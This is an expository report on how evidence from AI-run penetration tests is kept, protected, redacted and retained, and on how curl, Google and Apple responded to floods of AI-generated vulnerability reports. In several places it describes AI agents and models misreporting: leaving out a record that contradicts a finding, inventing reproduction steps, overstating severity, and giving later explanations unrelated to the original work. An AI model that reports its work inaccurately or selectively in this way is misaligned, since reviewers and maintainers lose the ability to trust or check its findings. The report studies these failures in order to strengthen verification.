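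### Citation, reproduction or both

The evidence a finding needs depends on the claims in it.

| Claim | What to cite | Is a reproduction needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A host reported a version | The scanner output | Only if the host may have changed |
| The host has a known flaw | The installed package and its supplier's notice | If those records don't settle it |
| A setting breaks a policy | The setting and the policy | No, but someone can read the setting again |
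| A program has a memory error | The test case and the detector's report | Yes, on a clean copy |
| An attacker can take over a host | The requests, responses and starting conditions | Yes, with a control |
| A repair worked | The change and the original test | Yes, with a review of the change |
| A scan found nothing | The hosts and tests it covered | A repeat can't prove absence |

When a claim needs a reproduction that nobody can safely run, the report can keep the claim as a candidate, cite the evidence so far and explain why it was not tested. The takeover claim about host .10 would stay in the report as a candidate, but C3 would not, because the supplier's notice shows that the installed package already has the fix.

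## How is stored evidence protected, and how long is it kept?

The package check that clears host .10 is only useful if it still exists, unchanged, when someone questions the finding. Suppose the harness stored it as R-019, after the scan (R-017) and the vendor's notice (R-018). An agent with write access to the folder could overwrite one of these files by mistake. The testing firm might want R-019 gone because it shows that a finding in its report was wrong. The client might want to make the evidence look less serious before an insurer sees it. An intruder who breaks into the firm's storage could change records to hide a route into the client's network, or delete everything.

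Cryptography can reveal most of these changes but can't restore a lost file, so the firm also needs a second copy that the agent can't reach, protected by a different password.

### Hashes and chains

A hash reveals an edit only if the person checking has a copy of the hash that the editor couldn't replace. The hash also depends on every byte of the file, so saving a text file with different line endings changes the hash even if the words stay the same. Hu and colleagues avoid such false alarms by fixing the order of the fields, the separators and the encoding of special characters before hashing. This step adds little time, since writing out the record of one run took them 0.19 milliseconds and checking it took 0.47 milliseconds.

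Separate hashes don't reveal a missing record. If someone deletes R-019 along with its hash, the other two records still match theirs. A hash chain ties the records together by computing each link from the record and the link before it. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two texts, the chain is:

```
link 1 = H(R-017)            = 4c1a
link 2 = H(link 1 ‖ R-018)   = 9e07
link 3 = H(link 2 ‖ R-019)   = b352
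```

These values are invented and much shorter than real ones. Suppose someone changes the affected versions in R-018 from "before 2.4.3" to "before 2.4.0", which would make host .10 look safe. A checker computes each link from the record and the stored link before it. For link 2 it gets 71dd, which doesn't match the stored 9e07.

The editor can replace 9e07 with 71dd, but then link 3 no longer matches. If the editor also replaces link 3 with e8c4, the whole chain is consistent again.

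| | Only R-018 edited | Whole chain rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | Matches | Matches |
| Link 2 | Stored 9e07, computed 71dd | Matches (71dd) |
| Link 3 | Matches (b352) | Matches (e8c4) |
| Copy of link 3 kept elsewhere (b352) | Matches | Doesn't match |

A computer can rewrite a chain of three thousand records in a moment, so a chain offers little protection against someone who controls the storage unless another person holds a copy of the last link. The copy also exposes a deletion from the end of the chain. If someone deleted R-019, the chain would end at 9e07 and still pass every internal check, but 9e07 would not match the copy.

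A Merkle tree serves the same purpose when a recipient should see only some of the records. Software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To show that R-018 is one of 1,024 records, the firm has to supply only the record and ten hashes, which take up 320 bytes. With a chain, it would also have to supply something for every later record. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees to show that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries.

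### Who can sign, and who can check

A signature shows that whoever produced it held a particular key. With a shared-key signature, the kind on Basu's receipts, the same key creates and checks the signature. This works well inside the testing firm, because an intruder who gets into the files and alters a record can't create a valid signature for it without the key.

The code on R-018 is weak proof for anyone outside the firm. To check it, the client must compute it again, which requires the key. But with the key, the client could also change the version limit and compute a valid code for the altered notice. An insurer who received that notice couldn't tell whether the firm or the client had written it, and giving the insurer the key would only let the insurer forge notices too. If the firm keeps the key to itself, the client has to take the firm's word that the code is valid.

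With a public-key signature, the firm signs with a private key and publishes a second key that can check signatures but not create them. The client and the insurer can then verify R-018 but cannot forge it. The firm can still edit the record later and sign it again, and so can an intruder who steals the private key.

An outside timestamp helps reveal whether the firm has rewritten the chain. At the end of the test day, the firm sends only the last link's hash, b352, to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. If the firm rewrites the chain a month later, the new chain ends in e8c4, and the firm has no timestamp from the test day for that value. Emailing the last link to the client every evening provides much the same protection for free, though it may be harder to prove to an outsider when the email arrived.

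The timestamp proves only that the chain existed by 18:00, so it doesn't expose an edit made between the scan at 10:02 and then. A dishonest firm could also get timestamps for two chains, one with R-019 and one without, and later produce whichever suits it. Sending each link to the client as soon as the harness creates it would make this much harder.

### What no signature can repair

All of these methods protect a saved record even if it is wrong. If the harness cuts off the line about host .12 before saving R-017, the hash, signature and timestamp will still be valid, even though the record shows only two hosts. If the agent runs a scan through a route that the harness doesn't record, there is no record to hash, sign or timestamp.

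Hu and colleagues assume that the recorder is trustworthy and hash the trace only after the agent has answered. The hash therefore protects a version of the log that includes any earlier problems.

Numbering the tool calls helps a little in detecting missing receipts. Basu's software issues exactly one receipt per call, so a jump from 41 to 43 would show that one is missing. The software can't see the internal tool calls of some agents, such as another company's web agent, so it issues no receipts for their intermediate steps. Instead, it fetches the cited pages again and repeats calculations, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. These checks can reveal a false result but can't recover what the agent originally saw.

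The best remedy is a second record made on a system that someone else controls, because a forger would then have to change both records. Host .10, for example, may keep its own connection log, which the client holds. If R-017 describes a scan at 10:02 and the host's log shows no connection around that time, either one of the records is wrong or the scan reached another machine.

### Passwords and customer data in the output

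Raw output is sensitive because a successful test may return passwords, session tokens that let anyone who has them log in, or rows from a customer database. Protecting all the output from change also preserves this sensitive data, which makes the evidence store an attractive target.

The firm should therefore collect as little as the claim needs. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for organizations that handle payment cards, advises testers in its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) not to copy a database of card data to their own machines. A tester who finds card data should tell the organization immediately and document exactly what they accessed and how. The column names, a row count and one masked row are often enough to support a claim of database access.

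Some secrets will still end up in the record. Suppose R-020 contains this:

```
line 1   login test, 192.0.2.10
line 2   user: backup-admin
line 3   password: kestrels
line 4   result: logged in
```

If the harness hashed the file as a whole, removing the password would break the hash, and the client would have to trust the firm that nothing else had changed. The harness can avoid this if it prepares for redaction when it first saves the output:

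1. It generates a long random value, called a salt, for each line.
2. It hashes each line together with its salt.
3. It joins the four hashes and hashes the result. This final hash goes into the chain.

To redact line 3, the firm removes the text and its salt but leaves its hash:

```
line 1   login test, 192.0.2.10     salt 81f0
line 2   user: backup-admin         salt 3c9d
line 3   [removed: password]        hash d27b
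line 4   result: logged in          salt a604
```

The client computes the hashes of lines 1, 2 and 4, uses d27b as the hash of line 3, and hashes the four together. If the result matches the hash in the chain, the three visible lines are unaltered and in their original places.

The salt matters because a plain hash doesn't hide a short password. Anyone can hash guesses, starting with "password: aaaaaaaa", and compare each result with the hash on line 3. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters (26⁸), so a computer that tests 10 billion guesses a second would get through all of them in 21 seconds. Trying English words first would find "kestrels" much sooner. With a random 128-bit salt, the attacker would also have to guess the salt, which is far beyond any computer. The firm must remove the salt along with the password, because anyone who had the salt could go back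 to guessing the password alone.

Card numbers have the same weakness. A receipt or a truncated record may show the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number, which leaves a million combinations for the other six. The last digit is a checksum, so only about 100,000 of those combinations are valid. The 2015 guidance lists hashing among the acceptable ways for a tester to store card data, but someone with the truncated number could recover the full one from a plain hash in well under a second. Under the guidance, testers should preferably not store such data at all.

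Redaction also gives the firm a way to hide inconvenient output. The client can verify that line 3 is the original line, but not that it held a password rather than, for example, "account disabled". The firm should label each removal with a reason and let an agreed reviewer see the original. Someone also has to look for other copies of the password, which may appear in a recorded web request, the agent's transcript, and the logs of the company that hosts the model.

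### Encryption, access and deletion

Encryption keeps the records secret from an intruder who copies the disk, but it doesn't stop the intruder from deleting them. If the firm loses the key, it can no longer read the evidence. Access rights should be narrow. The harness needs permission to add records but not to change or delete them, and the agent needs no write access. Reviewers can be limited to one client's records at a time. The firm can require two people to approve any deletion before the agreed date.

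Stored evidence is hard to delete completely because backups contain copies. One solution is to encrypt each engagement's evidence, or each record, with its own key. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, but any copy that someone has already decrypted stays readable.

When the firm deletes a record, its link should stay in the chain so that the records on either side can still pass their checks. Each link has to be computed from a salted hash of the record instead of its text, so that it can be recomputed after the record is gone. The firm should also log who deleted the record, when and why. Otherwise an auditor who finds R-019 missing can't tell a routine deletion from a suspicious one.

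### How long must anyone keep it?

The clearest rule is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which requires covered organizations to keep the results of penetration tests, and of the repairs that follow, for at least 12 months. It's less clear whether "results" includes raw tool output. In its 2015 guidance, the council counted raw output and screenshots as evidence but noted that the standard had no rule on retaining a tester's evidence. It recommended that testers keep this evidence for a period, make it available to the client on request, and settle the terms for retention and destruction before the test begins. An organization that kept only the final report might meet the 12-month rule but be unable to check the report's claims against the raw output.

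The standard requires a penetration test at least once a year and another test after repairs, so keeping evidence for twelve months is barely enough. A firm that deletes it then may no longer have it when the next tester checks whether last year's flaw has returned.

PCI DSS allows companies that host systems for many customers to give those customers redacted test results, provided enough remains to prove that the required testing and repairs took place. Line-by-line hashes would suit this well, although the standard doesn't require them.

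The retention rule is the same whether a person or a model ran the test. However, a test run entirely by an AI agent might not count as the required penetration test, even if the company keeps excellent records of it. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts automated tools as part of the work, but it describes penetration testing as "a highly manual process" and refers to "a competent manual attacker" in the objective.

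WithPCI's *10.5.1 Retain audit log history for at least 12 months* quotes a separate requirement to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. These logs can serve as the second recorder if they show the tester's connections.

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. Providers must also keep technical documentation of how they built the system available for ten years, but this requirement doesn't cover records of what the system did in use.

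None of these duties applies yet. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

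Most AI agents that run security tests will probably never fall under these rules. The closest high-risk category is safety components of critical infrastructure, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage of the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that monitors an energy grid's network for intruders, which the Commission doesn't consider high-risk. That system only observes and runs separately from the grid's controls. The page gives no example of a penetration-testing agent, and one that tests live grid controls could do physical damage, so it resembles the monitoring system less. The recital's wording would still seem to exclude it.

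In the United States, NIST Special Publication 800-115, by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), gives practical recommendations for security testing. Fluid Attacks' *NIST 800-115* lists data collection and data transmission among the topics it covers. Recommendations become binding when an organization adopts them, as in the University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard*, which requires tests to follow both SP 800-115 and the PCI guidance. A contract or policy that adopts the guide for penetration tests would normally also cover tests run by AI agents, even though the guide is much older than such agents.

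| Rule | Period | Does it apply to an AI-run test? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, test and repair results | At least 12 months | Yes, if it is part of the testing that PCI DSS requires |
| PCI guidance, raw output | No fixed period | As a recommendation |
| EU AI Act, logs | At least 6 months, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not, unless the agent is a high-risk system |
| NIST SP 800-115 | Depends on the contract or policy | If the organization has adopted it |

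For a typical AI-run test outside the card industry, the contract will usually decide how long the evidence is kept. Data protection law can set an upper limit when the output contains personal data.

### What storage costs

Storage is rarely the reason to delete evidence. Consider an illustrative 40-hour engagement, with sizes that are assumptions:

| Material | Amount | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
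| Tool output | 5,000 calls | 40 KB | 200 MB |
| Web requests with responses | 100,000 | 50 KB | 5,000 MB |
| Screenshots | 2,000 | 500 KB | 1,000 MB |
| Action log | 105,000 entries | 0.3 KB | 32 MB |

The action log has one entry for each tool call and web request, with the time, target, status and a salted hash of the result, but not the result itself. Suppose the report cites 40 tool outputs, 100 web exchanges and 20 screenshots, which together take up about 17 MB. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the yearly cost of one copy would be:

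| What the firm keeps | Size | Cost of 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.2 GB | $1,500 |
| Cited output only | 17 MB | $4 |
| Cited output and the action log | 48 MB | $12 |

Keeping everything costs about $1.50 per engagement. A full recording of the network traffic would cost more, about $43 a year for 180 GB, assuming 40 hours of traffic at an average of 10 megabits per second. That is still small compared with the price of a penetration test. The greater drawback of keeping everything is the risk of holding thousands of uncited responses that may contain passwords and customer data.

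### What an auditor loses

If the firm keeps only the output that the report cites, it may delete evidence that contradicts a finding. Suppose the agent checked the installed package on host .10 but overlooked the result and reported the flaw anyway, citing R-017 and R-018. The firm would keep those two records and delete R-019, the only one that shows the fix. An auditor could then trace every citation to genuine output and wrongly conclude that host .10 had the flaw.

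The same policy deletes records of failed attacks, of control requests that should have failed but didn't, and of discoveries the agent left out of its report. It also deletes evidence for true claims, because agents often fail to cite what they found, as in Wang and colleagues' tests.

With the action log, the auditor would at least see this:

```
10:40   package query on 192.0.2.10   exit 0   1 line   hash 5d3e
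```

The entry doesn't contain the version, but it shows that someone checked the package and that the finding never mentions it. The auditor can ask why, or repeat the query if nobody has updated the host. If the client has a copy of the output and the firm has kept the salt, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that the copy matches the original.

Only the full record lets the auditor read "2.4.1-7" directly. Even then, someone has to find that line among thousands of outputs.

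A sensible compromise is to keep everything until the client has repaired the flaws, the tester has checked the repairs and the time for disputes has passed. After that, the firm can keep only the action log, the cited output and any other output about the hosts named in a finding. Software can select that other output by address, without relying on the model to judge which evidence matters. R-019 would be kept because it concerns host .10, whether or not the agent cited it.

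## What evidence do recipients require, and does it help them?

The complete file on host .10 would suit an auditor but would be of little use to the volunteers who maintain ExampleHTTP. The scan shows that one server reports an old version, and the maintainers already know that versions before 2.4.3 have a flaw. If someone reports a new flaw, they need a way to reproduce it in the current code. Since 2025, large numbers of AI-written reports have led maintainers and companies to specify more exactly what they want, and some have stopped accepting certain reports.

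### How curl's rules changed

Curl's history is unusually well documented because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about it publicly. In May 2025, he began asking people who submitted security reports whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent "AI slop" (careless AI-generated reports). Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Stenberg said curl had not yet received a single valid security report made with AI help.

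Two months later, in his blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were slop and about 5% were real vulnerabilities. Three or four people worked on each report, usually for about 30 minutes each but sometimes for up to three hours. At 20 reports per real vulnerability, that is 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability.

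Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved its intake from HackerOne, a commercial reporting platform, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), also on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg called the move a mistake and announced that curl would return to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. GitHub had sent full reports by ordinary email, offered no labels for marking slop, and gave the team no way to publish invalid reports. Curl publishes every report once it has dealt with it, so outsiders can check its rejections too.

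Stenberg (2026) reported in his weekly email of February 27 that curl received eight reports during its month on GitHub and confirmed one. The end of payments may not be the only reason for the low number, because new reports arrived as soon as the HackerOne page reopened.

By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that their quality was "way higher than ever before". The team could not keep up, and it took no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub so that others can help assess and fix them.

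In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities with reproducers, which are programs or instructions that trigger the problem. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se:

| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

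The reports mostly described the code correctly but overstated the importance of the problems they found. A reproducer can show that an odd combination of options makes curl misbehave, but not that anyone would use that combination. The curl project had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

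In its current policy, curl asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. In his guide for reporters, *Do excellent vulnerability reports* on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg says a good report also includes a reproducer the team can run, a proposed patch, and the earliest version that has the flaw. He now thinks it largely doesn't matter whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

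### Google asked for stronger proof, then stopped

In September 2025, Google's open-source bounty program already asked reporters for a proof of concept that Google could build against a recent version of the software, instructions for reproducing the problem and, if available, a crash dump (a record of the software's state when it failed). Reporters also had to describe the impact and how an attack would work.

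By March 2026, Google's reward program was receiving many AI-generated reports that invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others that described real errors in code an attacker couldn't reach (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google dropped some of its smaller rewards and demanded stronger proof for certain tiers of projects, such as a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source software. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presents this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but the Google statement it quotes asks only for better proof.

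The new rules did not solve the problem. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the open-source software itself) because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google may still take some of these reports through its Cloud program and has promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about the software supply chain, such as a way to tamper with a published package (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

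People can still submit reports without the required proof, and someone has to open each report to check. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by using software to run each proof and by deducting points for failures. A bounty program could do the same for crashes, but it would need isolated machines because it would be running strangers' code.

Google has kept its program for Chrome open. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Google now prefers concise reports "containing only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

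Good evidence doesn't help if nobody has time to fix the flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for several open-source projects, paused its payouts in 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI-assisted discovery had outgrown projects' capacity to fix flaws. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that each report means verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the bug appeared, and writing a public advisory. A reproducer mainly shortens the verification.

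### Apple's limit and a real macOS flaw

Apple limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once, and anyone who reaches the limit must wait 30 days before filing again, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time. Apple introduced the rule after its engineers received many convincing reports of invented or purely theoretical flaws, as Leong (2026) explains in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*.

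The rule also stopped a real report. Bynario, a seven-person Italian security startup, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026, it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks and tried to report five, but Apple's system blocked the reports because the firm had reached its limit. One was a flaw in Screen Sharing, which lets people control a Mac remotely. An attacker who could already log in with an older type of password could use the flaw to run commands with full control of the machine.

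TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* says that Apple later contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw on July 27, so the limit delayed the report but did not suppress it. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* says that Apple credited Bynario's founder and two other researchers. If the other two found the flaw independently, Apple might have learned of it anyway. But the limit applied to Bynario's working attack just as it would have to an invented one, and it affects the most productive researchers as much as the most careless.

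Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, has also changed its policy on AI-generated reports. Sims says Bugcrowd complained about polished reports that took up reviewers' time and contained little information about security.

| Recipient | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| curl | A brief explanation in the reporter's own words; preferably also a reproducer, a patch and the affected versions |
| Chrome | A concise report with a reproducer and only the other material Google needs |
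| Google's open-source program | No new reports of product vulnerabilities; supply-chain reports still accepted |
| Apple | A limited number of open reports, with a 30-day wait at the limit |

None of these rules calls for the agent's trace or its prompt, though the Eclipse Foundation would like reporters to share the prompt. A maintainer who runs a reproducer gets new raw output on their own machine, so nobody has to trust a stored copy. That isn't possible for host .10, because only its owner can run tests on it, so the owner has more use for the original records.

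### What a proof requirement filters out

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 5% describe real vulnerabilities, as at curl in 2025. The project then requires a reproducer for each report. Assume that 90% of the real reports can meet this requirement and that either 10% or 50% of the others appear to meet it.

| | No requirement | 10% of bad reports pass | 50% of bad reports pass |
|---|---|---|---|
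| Real reports left | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Other reports left | 950 | 95 | 475 |
| Share that are real | 5% | 32% | 9% |

In both cases, requiring a reproducer makes the project miss five real vulnerabilities. If reproducers are hard to fake, the project avoids 860 reviews. If half of the bad reports come with something that looks like a reproducer, the requirement still halves the number of reports to review, but reviewers must review more than ten bad reports for each real one.

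Reproducers have become much easier to write. Stenberg says they were once a complicated part of a reporter's work and are now "just a prompt or two". *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept* (2025), a post on sethmlarson.dev by a member of several open-source security teams, describes a common pattern in which the reproducer contains the flaw but also calls the project's code, so the project appears to be at fault. For example, a reproducer could pass untrusted text to a function whose documentation warns against doing so, and it would work every time even though the maintainers had nothing to fix.

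The five lost reports might include some of the most serious flaws. A flaw that appears only under heavy load, or only on a company's live system, is hard to package as a program that anyone can run. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security consultancy SRLabs suggests a more flexible rule that would accept a reproducer, a failing test, or an argument that traces a path from attacker-controlled input to a sensitive action. The argument is the easiest for a model to invent, so it should cite the exact lines of code along the path.

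A proof requirement adds little burden for researchers who already test their findings. One researcher, who built an AI system to look for flaws in software written in Rust, reported in a message published by Openwall (2026) that running a proof of concept had confirmed 63 findings. The researcher called this step "the main quality gate". Of the 71 reports sent to maintainers, 33 had been fixed or otherwise resolved and 38 were still open, so a limit on open reports would be a bigger obstacle for this researcher than a proof requirement.

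Security staff who use AI tools face the same problem before they report anything. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* describes a survey of security practitioners by Pentest-Tools, which sells testing software. Nine in ten of those who had used AI to generate findings said the results needed "significant manual validation". But just over six in ten said this applied to only 5% to 25% of findings, while 27% said it applied to more than a quarter. One respondent gave an anecdote about two days spent on 300 findings, 250 of which were junk.

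The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and ITPro's article omits the number of respondents and the full wording of the questions. The survey is decent evidence that checking AI findings is a common complaint, but it can't show how much less checking would be needed with better evidence.

### What an experienced outsider needs

International Standard on Auditing 230, *Audit Documentation*, requires financial auditors to document their work so that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand what they did and when, what evidence they obtained, what they concluded about significant matters, and the main judgments behind those conclusions. The documentation must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it.

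The standard doesn't bind penetration testers, but they can apply it to the ExampleHTTP finding by imagining an experienced tester who has never seen this engagement.

| What the outsider must understand | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| The work, its timing and its extent | A version scan of three hosts at 10:02, with no answer from .12, and a package check on .10 at 10:40 |
| The results and evidence | R-017 with version 2.4.1, R-018 with the vendor's notice, R-019 with package 2.4.1-7, and the supplier's notice |
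| The conclusion | Host .10 has the fix, although it reports an affected version |
| The main judgment | The package number is better evidence than the displayed version, because the supplier added the fix in 2.4.1-5 |
| The people responsible | The agent that ran each test, and the person who reviewed the finding, with dates |

The harness can supply most of the first two rows and the agents' names, but a person or a model has to write the conclusion and the judgment, and a person has to take responsibility for the review. A trace alone would not pass this test because the outsider would have to work out the reasoning, much as the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' experiment had to piece together the evidence.

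Two other parts of the standard address problems that AI agents often have. Under one, auditors who find information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter must record how they dealt with it. For host .10, the agent must record in the file why R-019 outweighs R-017 and R-018. An agent that reported the flaw but left out R-019 would break this rule even if all its citations were correct.

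Under the standard, a spoken explanation can clarify the file but isn't adequate support by itself. A model's later explanation of its conclusion has a similar limit, because the model may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the original work. The reason should therefore go into the file when the agent makes the decision.

The audit standard and the bounty rules serve different needs. A good reproducer with a two-sentence explanation would satisfy curl's maintainers, but an auditor would also need to see what else the tester had tried. The complete file would show this, but it would be the kind of long report that curl's maintainers complain about. A tester can serve both by starting with a short, human-written explanation and linking to the records.

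### Do clearer reports help developers?

The closest experiment tested how reports are written, not whether they link to evidence. In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues built SECGen, a program that uses GPT-4o to rewrite the output of the code analyzer CodeQL in fixed sections. The sections explain the problem, its location, why it matters and how an attacker might use it. They also suggest a fix and list the tools used.

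The researchers gave 25 developers three C programs of about 100 lines each, all of which used memory that was no longer valid. Each developer worked with one report from SECGen, one from CodeQL and one from AmazonQ, an AI-assisted analyzer, in varying order. They answered questions about the flaw and then tried to repair it. Fourteen of the developers were graduate students, and the researchers classed only four of the 25 as security experts.

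| Compared with SECGen | CodeQL | AmazonQ |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the flaw | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
| Time for a correct repair | About 105 seconds longer | No correct repairs |

The comparison with AmazonQ is weak evidence about presentation because AmazonQ's reports were wrong about two of the three programs. The comparison with CodeQL is fairer, since SECGen starts from CodeQL's own results. SECGen's extra explanation didn't measurably improve developers' understanding of the flaw. They repaired it faster with SECGen, but SECGen suggested a fix and CodeQL didn't, which Mamede and colleagues also think is the likely reason.

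The headline result, that developers needed only 67% as much time with SECGen as with CodeQL, comes from estimates of 211 and 316 seconds for the first program. For the second program, the statistical model subtracts another 316 seconds, which gives a repair time of about minus 105 seconds with SECGen for someone without security experience. A model that predicts negative times doesn't describe the data well, so the 67% is weak evidence, although developers may well have been faster with SECGen.

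The most relevant result for traceability is self-reported. When asked which parts of a report improved their comprehension, 24 of the 25 developers chose the location of the flaw. The location is a simple kind of citation because it lets the reader go straight to the code.

### Do readers open citations?

A citation helps only if someone follows it, and research on ordinary AI answers suggests few people do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. Most of those searches probably had little at stake, so a security reviewer would presumably click more often.

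Citations can also increase trust even when people don't read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

By the same effect, citing R-017 could make an unsupported takeover claim more convincing. Showing the cited line next to the claim would reduce this risk, because the reader could see the mismatch without opening anything.

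Nobody has measured whether LEDGER's graph or AIDA's ledger makes human reviewers faster or more accurate. A useful experiment would give reviewers the same findings with no links, with correct links, or with some links pointing to the wrong record, and measure how many errors they catch and how long they take. The wrong links matter most because they would show whether reviewers read the evidence or only notice that it's there.
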